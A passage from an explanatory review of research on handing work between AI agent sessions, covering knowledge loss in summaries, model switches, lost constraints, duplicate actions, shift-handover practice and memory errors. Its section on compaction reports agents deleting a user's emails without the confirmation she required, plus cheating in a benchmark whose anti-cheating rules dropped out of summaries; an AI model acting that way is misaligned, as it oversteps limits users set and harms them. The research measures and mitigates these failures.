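Liu concludes that changing the agent does not hurt performance, but with only ten worlds per model, the estimates are too rough to show that the effect is exactly zero. The 95% interval for gpt-6.1-sol runs from −0.57 to 0.53, and the one for gpt-5.6-terra reaches 0.84. Fresh instances of gpt-6-astra did better than the agent that had played all the lives, possibly because that agent's conversation also contained its own earlier guesses, many of them presumably wrong, while its replacements saw only what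 had happened.

Choosing the worlds with the largest measured loss probably exaggerates the effect, because some will have qualified through bad luck in Relay. The full set of 56 worlds avoids this problem. In that set, giving the writer the record raised gpt-6.1-sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16, recovering about 60% of the 0.64 marks it had lost.

### Why summaries of summaries lose most

Suppose the supplier lowers its price only after B has agreed to a longer notice period. In the first session, B asks for a discount and the supplier refuses. In the third, B accepts the longer notice period, and in the fourth, the supplier offers a discount. Anyone who reads all four sessions together can spot the pattern. But B's note from the first session probably says only that the supplier refused a discount, since B had no reason then to think the notice period mattered. In later sessions, B can't compare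 details that were left out of its notes.

Liu explains the loss the same way. A rule that takes several lives to discover exists at first only as scattered observations. The writer doesn't know which observations matter and leaves them out, so no later agent can put them together.

The notes themselves support this. Liu had another model read each note and answer a multiple-choice question about each fact in the agents' world. For gpt-6.1-sol, 89% of the facts that were correct in one note were still correct in the next, so agents rarely lost a conclusion once they had reached it. A fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. Wrong statements were uncommon, but the next writer repeated most of them. On the hardest worlds, giving the writer the record raised the rate at which missing facts appeared from 8% to 16% per handover. If those rates applied at each of the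 seven handovers in a chain, a fact missing from the first note would have a 44% chance of appearing by the end in Relay and a 70% chance with the record.

Better instructions to the writer made little difference. On its ten worst worlds, gpt-6.1-sol scored 1.65 with the ordinary request, 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one, and 1.57 when asked for a ledger of what it had confirmed, what it had ruled out and what was still open. With a limit of 1,500 characters, it scored 3.83 with the ordinary request and 3.49 when asked to mark which rules it had verified and to record unexplained observations. An instruction can improve how a writer presents its knowledge, but these writers did not yet know the rules, because the evidence they needed was in lives they had never seen.

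Longer notes helped much more. Ordinary notes of 600 characters raised the score from 1.65 to 2.48, and 1,500 characters raised it to 3.83. Liu thinks longer notes partly substitute for the record because they have room for observations as well as conclusions. At 1,500 characters, a writer who could read the record scored 3.47, which was no better than at 300 and somewhat below the ordinary chain. For this model, then, access to the record helped only when notes had to be very short.

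### Stronger models lose on harder worlds

Liu also grouped the worlds by how many lives gpt-6.1-sol needed to reach the goal when it kept its whole history. The loss from handing over was 0.03 marks in the 13 worlds it solved within two lives, 0.62 in the 20 that took three or four, and 1.01 in the 23 that took longer or that it never solved.

A handover loses little when a model understands a world in one life, because it can write down the answer, or when it could not learn the world even with its full history, because it has nothing to pass on. The loss is greatest in worlds that a model can learn only by combining several lives, and those worlds differ between models. The two strongest models lost most in the machine worlds, such as the one with the dials, and in the craft worlds. The four weaker models learned little in the machine worlds under any sequence condition. They lost most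 in the tool, care and trade worlds, where the strongest models lost little. A firm that upgrades B's model can expect fewer losses on what B already does well, but new ones if it uses the upgrade to give B harder negotiations.

The experiment uses small, synthetic worlds, and Liu does not claim that the size of the loss applies to software engineering or other real work. The six models come from only two providers, and Liu ran the two intermediate conditions on three models, mostly where the loss was largest. The code is not public, so other researchers cannot yet rerun the experiment or inspect the worlds.

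Liu recommends keeping the full record in separate storage and letting the writer of each new summary read it, arguing that this uses storage but not context. That is true for the agent that receives the summary, but the writer still has to read the record. In these worlds, all eight lives fit into one conversation. Six weeks of negotiations might not, and models recall less accurately as their context grows. The writer would then have to search the record for the relevant parts, and Liu did not test how well that works.

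### Chains of people

Liu modelled the experiment on *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021), in which people played unfamiliar video games in chains of eight. Each person had two lives per game and then wrote a message of any length to the next player. The chains improved nearly as fast as people who played alone with unlimited lives. The messages covered how the game worked, which goals were valuable, what was dangerous and which strategies succeeded. Tessler and colleagues also found that the knowledge in the messages grew over the generations because the best players revised and expanded what they had inherited.

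This comparison doesn't yet show that people hand over better than models. The human players could write as much as they liked and had two lives to learn from, while Liu's agents could write only 300 characters and had one life. Liu's agents also met a new version of the world each time, so passing on a route was useless, and many of the rules took several lives to discover.

People can fail in the same way when the knowledge is more abstract. Prystawski's *Discovering and (occasionally) transmitting abstract knowledge in a crafting game* compared individuals who played 40 rounds with chains of four people who played 10 rounds each. The individuals' items became significantly more valuable over the rounds, but the chains' items did not. The messages varied widely in how helpful they were, and Prystawski suggests that chains may improve only if people can learn selectively from the good ones.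 People can't do that when each of them receives only one message from one predecessor.

### When the work itself survives

A successor in Liu's worlds inherits only the note, but a programmer who takes over from a colleague also gets the code. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much a note adds in that situation.

The researchers had an agent running on the model Qwen start repairing 75 real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, which includes tests that show whether a repair works. They interrupted the agent at up to three points: after its first edit to the code, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This produced 181 unfinished states. From each one, a successor continued with either the code alone or the code plus one of the following: a full log of the earlier work, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed fields.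 The successors ran on Qwen, Gemma and Devstral, three openly available models.

KC and Budathoki use the term "handoff debt" for the extra work a successor has to do because the handover was inadequate. They counted this work in events, meaning actions by the agent and responses from its tools. A Qwen successor typically needed 99 events with the code alone, 41 with the full log, 53 with a summary and 55 with a structured note. Across all three successors, the added information cut the median number of events by 20% to 59% and the number of tokens the model had to read by 42% to 63%. The full log made the first prompt about twelve times as long, but it still saved tokens overall because the successor did much less searching and retesting.

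The share of repairs that worked rose by much less. Qwen succeeded in 46.4% of cases with the code alone, 52.5% with the log and 51.4% with a summary. For Qwen and Gemma, the gains from either kind of note were small enough to be due to chance. Only Devstral, which did worst with the code alone, clearly gained from notes as well as from the log. Its success rate rose from 34.3% to between 43.6% and 49.2%.

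These rates include 61 of the 181 states in which the repair already worked and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 states where work remained and nothing else was broken, successors with only the code finished 13.6% to 23.6% of the repairs. With the best form of added information, they finished 23.6% to 28.2%.

A coding successor can recover much of what its predecessor learned by reading the files and running the tests again, so poor notes mostly make the work slower and more expensive. Liu's agents could also investigate for themselves, but they could not repeat in a single life the observations made over several earlier lives. Agent B is more like Liu's agents, because it cannot rerun last month's meeting with the supplier. In both studies, notes in a fixed format had no consistent advantage over free text.

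### When a different model takes over

Liu found no loss from a change of agent when the new agent was another instance of the same model. Companies also change the model partway through a task, for example to a more capable one when a cheap model gets stuck. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) studied such switches in *The Handoff Tax*, using all 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

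The second model always inherited the edited files. In addition, it received the full history including the first model's reasoning, or a summary, or nothing beyond a message that another agent had worked on the task. Ganz and colleagues express the result as the share of the gap between the two models that the combination recovers:

share recovered = (combination − weaker model alone) / (stronger model alone − weaker model alone)

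For instance, on the tasks where a switch took place, Luna alone solved 58.7% and Sol alone solved 83.7%. When Sol took over Luna's files without the history, the pair solved 79.7%. The share of the gap between Luna and Sol that was recovered is therefore (79.7 − 58.7) / (83.7 − 58.7) = 21/25, or 84%.

| What the second model receives | Claude: share recovered | Claude: cost per task | GPT: share recovered | GPT: cost per task |
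|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stronger model takes over** | | | | |
| Files and full history | 47% | $1.61 | 36% | $0.36 |
| Files and first model's summary | 60% | $0.75 | 40% | $0.27 |
| Files only | 64% | $0.81 | 84% | $0.50 |
| **Weaker model takes over** | | | | |
| Files and full history | 50% | $0.51 | 79% | $0.41 |
| Files and first model's summary | 56% | $0.52 | 72% | $0.43 |
| Files only | 28% | $0.59 | 53% | $0.43 |

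When a stronger model took over from a weaker one, it did better with only the files than with the full history. The reverse was true when a weaker model took over from a stronger one. The difference was statistically clear in both directions for both model families. With the Claude models, discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus would have solved more tasks than continuing from Haiku's full history, and it would have cost less, at $0.90 including the wasted work.

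This limits Liu's claim without contradicting it. Both weaker models benefited from another model's history, so such a history is not harmful in itself. The harm seems to come from inheriting a weaker model's work, which contains wrong turns that the stronger model would not have taken but may now follow. Telling Opus that a different model had produced the earlier messages raised the pass rate only from 69.3% to 70.5%.

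Liu's successors received the earlier screens and actions but none of the reasoning, while those of Ganz and colleagues received the reasoning as well. Ganz and colleagues did not test a history without the reasoning, which would show whether the observations or the first model's interpretations caused the damage.

Recovery also depends on the kind of task. On 200 questions that required long web searches, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 95.8% of the gap after taking over Luna's full history. Luna's findings were evidently still useful to Sol, though using both models cost more than using Sol from the start. In conversations that revealed the requirements gradually, Opus recovered 86% of the gap after taking over from Haiku, because only Opus had the complete task.

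KC and Budathoki's results fit this pattern. Devstral, the successor that solved the fewest repairs on its own, gained most from Qwen's log. If the firm replaces B's model on the supplier contract with a better one, it should keep the record of what the supplier said and offered, but it has less reason to pass on all of the old model's reasoning about what the supplier wanted.

### When splitting the work pays

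If every handover loses something, one might expect a single agent to do better than a chain whenever the work fits into its context window. The argument for splitting is that accuracy falls as the context fills up. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), Anchan and Sen weigh the two costs against each other in a simple mathematical model. (Their "handoff tax" is the loss from replacing an agent's history with a summary, which is different from what Ganz and colleagues measure.)

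Their example is an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. If a step fails with probability ε, its cost is g = −ln(1 − ε), which is close to ε when failures are rare. The advantage of this measure is that the costs of successive steps add up. Anchan and Sen choose the following illustrative values:

- Each transaction adds k = 400 tokens to the context.
- Each additional token raises the cost of a step by λ = 0.000005.
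- A handover note is s = 300 tokens long.
- Each handover costs h = 0.02 through lost information.

Compare one agent that checks all L transactions with a chain of fresh agents that check one each. At step t, the single agent's context is longer than a fresh agent's by k(t − 1) − s tokens, and each of these adds λ to its cost. Over steps 2 to L, this comes to

λ(L − 1)(kL/2 − s).

The chain makes L − 1 handovers and pays h for each of them. Dividing both totals by L − 1 shows that the chain does better when λkL/2 − λs > h, or

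L > 2(h + λs) / (λk) = 2(0.02 + 0.0015) / 0.002 = 21.5.

One agent should therefore check ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and the chain does better from 22 onwards. But handing over after every transaction is wasteful, and for long ledgers the best number of transactions per agent is about √(2h/λk) = √20, or between four and five. If accuracy did not fall as the context grew, λ would be zero and splitting the ledger would never help.

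Anchan and Sen then tested the approach with gpt-oss-20b, a small openly available model. They measured how its errors increased with context length and how much error a handover added, and used this to predict that a chain of agents handling five transactions each would start to outperform a single agent at around 10 transactions. At 20 transactions, the chain got the final balance right in 64% of ledgers and the single agent in 49%. At 50 transactions, the chain was right in 18% and the single agent in 4%, and at 100, the chain was right in 10% and the single agent in none.

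The predicted direction was correct at all three lengths, but every test was beyond the predicted crossover, so the tests don't show where the crossover actually is. Anchan and Sen also chose their method of analysis after the runs were complete, and their estimate of the handover cost is too uncertain to rule out zero. A model that handles long contexts better would reach the crossover later.

Their calculation also assumes that every handover sets the work back by the same amount. This is reasonable for a ledger, where the writer knows in advance that the successor will need the balance, the amounts on hold and the latest transactions. Liu's results suggest that a handover sets the work back much more when the writer is still working out what matters. In the supplier example, agent C can hand over its payments at almost any point because a short list covers them. Agent B should finish a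 round of negotiation before a new session takes over. If it can't, its successor needs the supplier's messages as well as B's summary.

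## What happens to promises, finished actions and limits at a handover

If one payment is missing from Agent C's short list of payments, C's next session may pay the supplier twice. Besides knowledge about the supplier, the successor needs the *commitments* the firm has made, the *completed actions* it must not repeat, the *open obligations* it still has to meet, the *limits* on how it may do the work, and the *authority* to act for the firm.

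Suppose that in week four B has agreed on a price of $38,000 a year, which the manager has approved, and C has paid a $5,000 deposit. The firm must return the signed contract by Friday. In week one, the manager wrote in one message that first-year spending, including all fees, must stay below $40,000, but nobody copied this limit into the notes file. B and C now start new sessions from summaries.

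| Item | In the example | What can happen if the summary omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | B has agreed to $38,000 a year | B offers $36,000, and the supplier concludes that the firm breaks its word |
| Completed action | C has paid the deposit | C pays it again |
| Open obligation | The signed contract is due on Friday | Nobody returns it, and the offer lapses |
| Limit | First-year spending must stay below $40,000 | B accepts a $3,000 set-up fee, which brings the total to $41,000 |
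| Authority | The manager has approved the price but no other terms | B waits for an approval it already has, or treats the approval as covering the fee too |

Some of these omissions are easier to repair than others. C can find the deposit in the bank's records, and B can find the agreed price in the supplier's emails, if they check. But the spending cap is recorded only in one old message, so B can negotiate a complete and sensible contract without seeing any sign of it.

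### Limits that drop out of summaries

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, reported that her agent had started deleting her emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) staged a similar situation 100 times. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. The agent then received a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions.

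In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions were among the 75 where the summary left it out. Repeating the instruction right after compaction lowered the number of sessions with deletions to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary could also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request to suggest deletions into a plan to delete promotional emails and spam.

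Wang and colleagues call such an instruction a side constraint. It restricts how the agent may pursue the task's goal without changing the goal, and it stays in force until the user withdraws it or it no longer applies. To measure how many constraints compaction preserves, they inserted 15 at the start of long histories of chats, tool use and online research. The compaction methods they tested kept 17% on average. The methods usually kept more when the constraints were placed near the end of the history or stated more emphatically. They also kept more in shorter histories, and some kept about 90% in tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens. The manager's cap is close to the worst case because it was stated once, early in a long project.

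The inserted constraints often had little to do with the surrounding text, and many of the histories were assembled from separate conversations, so a summariser could reasonably treat an old instruction as part of a finished conversation. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested 126 constraints that were already part of real software tasks, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

Stronger models in ordinary use do much better overall. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with Claude Code. Of the 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, 81% were still in the next summary, or about 75% according to a second judge model. But the losses were very uneven:

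| Kind of constraint | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Those figures cover one compaction, but a long job goes through many. Salle and colleagues measured the effect of repeated compaction in a benchmark where agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Three anti-cheating rules forbid the agent from copying the original, using the internet or submitting work derived from the original. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, although the request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

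The benchmark scores showed little sign that the rules had been lost. Scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed with the number of compactions, because the agents could recover their progress from their own files. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, which does not include the rules. They did not find that losing the rules caused cheating, since the cheating in their runs began before the first compaction.

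One remedy is to keep limits in a list separate from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and copy any constraint into such a list, which the software attached to every summary. The list kept between 90% and 95% of the constraints. In test questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that complied with the constraint rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. For the supplier contract, the list would also need a way to record changes. Otherwise, if the manager later raised the cap to $45,000, B might have both figures in its context with no indication of which applies.

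### Taking over commitments and finished actions

A successor can have the right information and still act on it wrongly. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tests both finding information and acting on it with HSC-Bench, a set of 1,039 tasks published in October 2026. In 300 of them, the successor has to locate the code relevant to a software problem. The other 739 are synthetic tasks in which it continues unfinished work. For instance, if a user settled on a plan and later changed the region it applies to, the successor should keep the plan and update the region. In another kind of task, an agent has already changed the delivery address on an order, and the successor should report this without changing it again.

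Six models took over the same work from GPT-5 at the same points. In one condition, the successor received a recent transcript (the last part of the history, word for word). In the other, it received a structured state of the same length, in which GPT-4.1 had compiled the relevant facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work from the earlier history.

Each of the 739 continuation tasks has between 8 and 17 yes-or-no criteria. The mean score is the average share of criteria met, and the pass rate is the share of tasks in which the model met all of them. A model that meets nine of ten criteria on every task has a mean score of 90% and a pass rate of zero. The pass rate is the more useful figure if the missed criterion is that the model must not make the same payment twice.

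| Receiving model | Mean score: recent transcript | Mean score: structured state | Mean score: full history | Pass rate: recent transcript | Pass rate: structured state | Pass rate: full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.73 | 92.76 | 94.51 | 44.7% | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.19 | 91.05 | 92.77 | 41.1% | 50.2% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.29 | 89.54 | 92.65 | 35.0% | 47.2% | 55.3% |
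| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 86.71 | 89.84 | 92.37 | 36.7% | 47.2% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 77.96 | 85.83 | 90.65 | 30.7% | 42.9% | 53.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 82.78 | 79.45 | 88.90 | 27.5% | 36.5% | 42.2% |

The structured state raised every model's pass rate, including GPT-5.4's from 44.7% to 52.1%. Kimi K2 passed 67 more tasks, but its mean score fell by 3.33 points because it met fewer criteria on other tasks. Its scores rose by about 6 points on conversational tasks and fell by more than 9 points on tasks with tools. A firm that wanted Kimi K2 to take over payments could not rely on the higher pass rate alone.

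The gains in pass rate also depend on the criteria used. When Li and colleagues also required the order status to match in a second field of the report, the structured state lowered the pass rates of five models by 4 to 10 points, although most of these differences could be due to chance. The sixth, GPT-5.4, still gained 6 points. The mean scores, which rose for five of the six models, are therefore better evidence that the structured state helps than the pass rates.

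Format mattered more here than in the experiments on lost knowledge, where fixed fields had no consistent advantage over free text. GPT-5.4 passed 52.1% of tasks with the structured state and 42.8% with a prose summary. Some of the prose summaries were cut off to fit the length limit, but in tasks with complete summaries and equal access to the source material, the structured state still scored about 3 points higher on average. One possible reason is that commitments and completed actions are already settled when the writer records them, so a heading for each is a useful reminder, while a heading helps less with something the writer has not yet worked out.

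GPT-5.4 failed 42% of the tasks even with the full history, but only 14.7% when Li and colleagues gave it the correct final state directly. A large part of the difficulty was therefore working out from the history what currently applied.

In 19 of the order tasks, both the transcript and the structured state explicitly included the completed address change. The six models repeated the change in two of 114 attempts with the structured state and in none of 114 with the transcript. Repeating an address change is harmless, but repeating a deposit would cost $5,000. Across all the tool tasks, the structured state raised correct reporting of completed actions from 77.3% to 87.3%, but compliance with the rule against more than one update call stayed at about 95%, which is a reason to have software block repeated actions.

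### Continuing without paying twice

*Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes such software, using the example of an agent that has to pay an outstanding invoice and send the receipt. A cheap model picks invoice INV-42, the user confirms the choice and the payment goes through. Then a stronger model takes over. If it starts again, it pays the invoice a second time. If it picks another invoice, it overrides the user's choice, and if it declares the task finished, nobody receives the receipt.

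Their method, Residual Completion, works in five steps:

1. **List what is settled and what remains.** Before the successor proposes anything, the software collects confirmed choices and completed actions from the log and from receipts issued by the tools. It compares them with the user's request to find the open obligations, in some settings with a language model's help, and it specifies which kinds of action are allowed. It then freezes the list, so the successor cannot drop a task by forgetting to mention it.
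2. **Plan everything that remains.** The successor writes a plan for all the remaining work. Where possible, it tries the plan on a copy of the environment, in which sending an email has no effect outside. Later steps refer to the results of earlier ones by their source, such as "the message number returned by the send command", because the real number will differ from the one in the copy.
3. **Check the whole plan before making any real change.** The software rejects the plan if it would repeat or undo something settled, use an action that is not allowed or leave an open obligation uncovered.
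4. **Carry it out and collect receipts.** The software marks an obligation as met only when the real system returns a matching receipt. Success in the copy doesn't count.
5. **Stop if a step fails.** If the software rejects a plan before any real change, the successor can propose another one for the same list. If something fails after a real change, the attempt ends, and the next attempt needs a new list based on the new situation.

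The software has to see the whole plan. Checking actions one at a time can block a second payment, but it can't reveal that the plan has no step for sending the receipt. By the time that omission showed up, the agent might already have done something irreversible.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks, with GPT-5.4-mini starting the tasks and GPT-5.5 taking over, and added the parts one at a time:

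| Method of takeover | Average success |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 simply continues | 58.9% |
| With the frozen list | 62.1% |
| With the list and a complete plan | 65.4% |
| With the list, a complete plan and checked execution | 70.8% |

Working alone, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 69.6% of tasks. The combination performed about as well and cost 35% as much on average. The software stopped 124 takeovers, all before the successor had made any real change.

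The first step is the weak point. In an audit, the list omitted six of the 68 lasting changes that the tasks required. Other checks caught four of these omissions, but in the other two cases the system wrongly reported that the task was complete. The method also protects earlier decisions without checking whether they were good ones. If C had paid the deposit to the wrong supplier, the software would treat that payment as settled. Nor does the method undo actions, so if a plan fails halfway, the actions already taken remain in place.

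### When an orchestrator leaves out a requirement

An orchestrator hands over work every time it writes a brief for a sub-agent, and it may leave out a requirement that is still in its context. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found this in *AppSci-Bench* while testing whether models can build agents for businesses. In their harness, an orchestrator interviews a simulated customer, then delegates the programming to a sub-agent that receives only what the orchestrator writes.

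They checked 292 builds by seven models for details that are easy to trace. In 29 of them (9.9%), the orchestrator had a required detail but never included it in its messages to the sub-agents. In all 29, the missing detail was `file_data`, the name of the field that holds an attached document. In one build, Claude Opus 4.8 told the sub-agent that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The sub-agent guessed three other field names, so the finished agent could not read the contracts it was supposed to review.

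Of the 29 cases, 24 came from one task, reviewing documents for compliance with company policy. Its specification had no separate section on the input format. In that task, builds that had lost the field name scored 0.18 on average, and the others scored 0.44. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the field name. The 9.9% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often orchestrators omit requirements in general. It is a lower bound for these builds, because the check could not detect missing business rules or customers' answers, which have no fixed wording to search for.

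When the same agent read the specification and wrote the code, as in Claude Code and Codex, the three models tested that way never made this mistake. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give sub-agents the specification as a file so they no longer depend on a paraphrase. An orchestrator could pass on the manager's cap the same way, by attaching the manager's original message. If it only tells C to "pay the agreed charges", it leaves out a limit that may still be in its own context.

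### Shift handover in hospitals

Hospitals have the same problem at every change of shift, and they have measured how a fixed procedure affects harm to patients. *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents* explains the best-known procedure, I-PASS, whose letters stand for the parts of the handover: illness severity, a patient summary, an action list, situation awareness (with plans in case the patient's condition changes) and a synthesis by the receiver. The action list covers open obligations. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates the main points so that the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

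The main I-PASS study, from 2014, compared resident doctors' error rates in several children's hospital units before and after the hospitals introduced the mnemonic, along with training and an electronic handover tool. Before the change, there were 24 medical errors and four preventable adverse events per 100 admissions, according to *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs*. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* reports that errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%, while the emergency department article gives 26% for errors. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the mnemonic from that of the training and software, or rule out the effects of other changes over the same period.

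Later studies more often found better handovers than better outcomes for patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) analysed 705 handovers in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*. Eighteen months after the intervention, eight of nine handover elements had improved, but there was no statistically significant change in readmissions and several complications. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, an exploratory audit in Sudan from 2026, also found improvements in every element, despite supply shortages and fragmented information systems.

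Much of this applies to agents, especially the distinction between a complete note and a good result, which Li and colleagues also found with repeated updates. The last step, in which the receiver restates the task, is harder to copy. An outgoing doctor is still there to answer questions, but an instance of B may stop as soon as it has written its summary. A firm that wants its agents to use this step has to keep the old session running until the new one has finished restating the task.

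### When does responsibility pass?

*Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes a handover as a transfer of both information and accountability. In a handover between agents, the firm has to decide when the duty to finish the work passes to the successor. (Which people answer for a bad result after several handovers is a separate question.) Suppose B's session ends on Thursday evening and the signed contract is due on Friday.

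If responsibility passes when B *sends* its note, the log shows the exact time, and B keeps no duty that it can't fulfil after it stops. But if a server fault prevents the next session from starting until Monday, the duty on Friday belongs to a session that doesn't exist, and nothing in the rule prompts anyone to step in. The rule also lets a sender pass on its duty with a poor note. The orchestrators that omitted the field name had sent their briefs, so under this rule the sub-agents would have become responsible for the missing detail.

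If responsibility passes when the next session *accepts* the work, the harness can alert the manager if no acceptance arrives on Friday morning. *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation*, current guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), similarly treats a handover as a "data contract". The note has a fixed format, and the receiver has criteria for accepting it and can reject a note that doesn't fit the format. AWS also recommends time limits with automatic reassignment or an alert to a person, because two agents can wait for each other indefinitely while each appears to be working normally.

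Acceptance raises two problems. B's old session has ended and can't return the contract, so someone who can act, in this example the manager, has to hold the duty until Monday. The receiver also can't tell from the note alone that something is missing. A summary that omits the spending cap can still have every required field filled in, and the next session will accept it. Restating the note doesn't help, because the restatement will omit the cap too. The receiver, or software acting for it, has to compare the note with the full record, as Residual Completion does before the successor plans.

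A lost message can also leave two sessions responsible at once. If C's new session accepts the job of paying the next instalment but its confirmation never arrives, the old session may continue and both may pay. The firm can prevent this by having the software transfer access to the bank when the new session accepts the job, withdrawing it from the old session first.

It is better for the duty to act to pass to the receiver only when the receiver accepts it, provided that a named person is responsible until then and only one session at a time can make payments. The sender should still be responsible for the accuracy of its note, because the receiver cannot check everything in it. The receiver must also be able to accept some items and refuse others. For example, B's new session can take on returning the contract by Friday but refuse to agree to the $3,000 set-up fee. The fee then goes back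 to the manager, because the approval covered only the price.

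## How an agent's memory goes wrong over time

Even when a new session takes over every task correctly, it may inherit beliefs that were wrong from the start or have since become wrong. Suppose in week two the firm orders a trial delivery from supplier X, one of the competitors agent A is researching. The goods arrive three days late, and X blames a road closure. A writes "Supplier X is unreliable" in its memory. Over the following weeks, A's sessions will merge this entry with others, retrieve it, act on it and perhaps revise it, and each step can go wrong in a different way.

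### Writing: a guess becomes a fact

One late delivery has several possible explanations, and A's entry records only one. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from software. An agent sees several timeouts from an online service and stores "API X failed", which discards the possibility that the service was only limiting requests temporarily.

Memory products can also make a claim sound more certain than it was. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, which use a language model to turn conversations into stored facts. In one test, a user mentions that Alice has become an administrator, and she later loses those rights. When the session included this correction, both products stored it, and an agent relying on the memory wrongly granted none of her 16 requests. When the change happened outside the session, both products kept an unqualified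 statement that she was an administrator, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of the 16 requests with mem0 and 12 with LangMem.

The phrasing of a memory entry had a large effect on the models' decisions. Five models granted 81% of requests when the prompt stated Alice's administrator rights as a fact, but between 0% and 40% when it said she was "probably" an administrator. Labelling the entry "unverified" helped only some models. An instruction to distrust the memory made the agent refer every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. All three models tested made the right decisions when they could check a second source, a staff directory. Kwon used small, constructed scenarios and a directory that was always right, so the differences between phrasings are more informative than the exact percentages.

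Liao and colleagues propose storing several explanations, each with its own probability. If an explanation has probability p and a new observation supports it with strength d, the new probability is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

If A gives "X is often late" a probability of 0.3 and a second late delivery has a strength of 0.4, the probability rises to 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58. Support for a competing explanation lowers it to 0.25. The agent sees all the explanations when it retrieves the entry. This method had the best average results on two benchmarks, one of long conversations and one of household tasks in a text game. But the formula treats every observation as separate evidence, so two emails about the same late delivery could count as two late deliveries.

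### Consolidating: the details disappear

Agents merge memory entries to save space and make them easier to use. Agent A might combine its notes on five suppliers into a list with the entry "Deliveries: avoid X". The new entry omits the date, the road closure and the fact that there was only one delivery.

Some systems cause this kind of loss by design. A prompt in *Memory as Belief* (2026) includes the instruction to "Generalize one-off entities, numbers, compounds, and symbols". This suits the prompt's purpose of extracting methods for solving similar problems, but an agent in a later session needs the date and the number of deliveries to judge how far to trust the verdict on X.

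Ordinary memory tests may miss the damage. Ding and colleagues point out in their survey that a summary can score well on overall recall even after losing the exact date or identifier that a later action needs. Kwon reports from earlier work that a wrong conclusion stored without its source can be worse than an empty memory, because the model repeats the conclusion confidently instead of reporting that it has no answer.

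### Retrieving: the old version comes back

Suppose A later adds that X has changed its haulier and now delivers on time. Both entries are about X's deliveries, so a search that ranks entries by similarity to the question may not rank the newer one higher.

In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) tested memory retrieval on 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. On the 468 facts reserved for testing, similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time. Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but the model usually still received the old version. To isolate the effect of these extra outdated versions, Murshed compared two memories that returned the same first result for every question, one of which also returned more outdated versions. Without visible dates, the additional outdated versions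 lowered two models' accuracy by 29.5 and 65.6 points.

Overwriting old versions avoids the problem, and it cut the store from 995 entries to about 468. But the software has to recognise that two entries concern the same fact. Matching full names worked almost perfectly as long as every statement used them. When later statements used short forms, such as a surname alone, the current version came first for only 16.9% of questions, down from 97.2%. Software with a list of alternative names reached 77.6%. A's notes may call the same company "X", "X Logistics" and "the cheaper bidder", which would be at least as hard to match.

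A model may retrieve the right evidence and still not use it. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), an agent using mem0 answered 70% of questions correctly when it retrieved only the factual evidence, but 36% when it also retrieved a memory that contradicted that evidence. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered performance by an average of 10% to 28% across four memory set-ups. If the manager doubts A's verdict on X, it is better to ask for the delivery records than to ask whether A is sure.

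### Acting: contrary evidence never arrives

A now leaves X off its shortlist, so the firm stops ordering from X. Without new orders, X can't make an on-time delivery that would contradict the entry in A's memory. Liao and colleagues call this self-reinforcing error.

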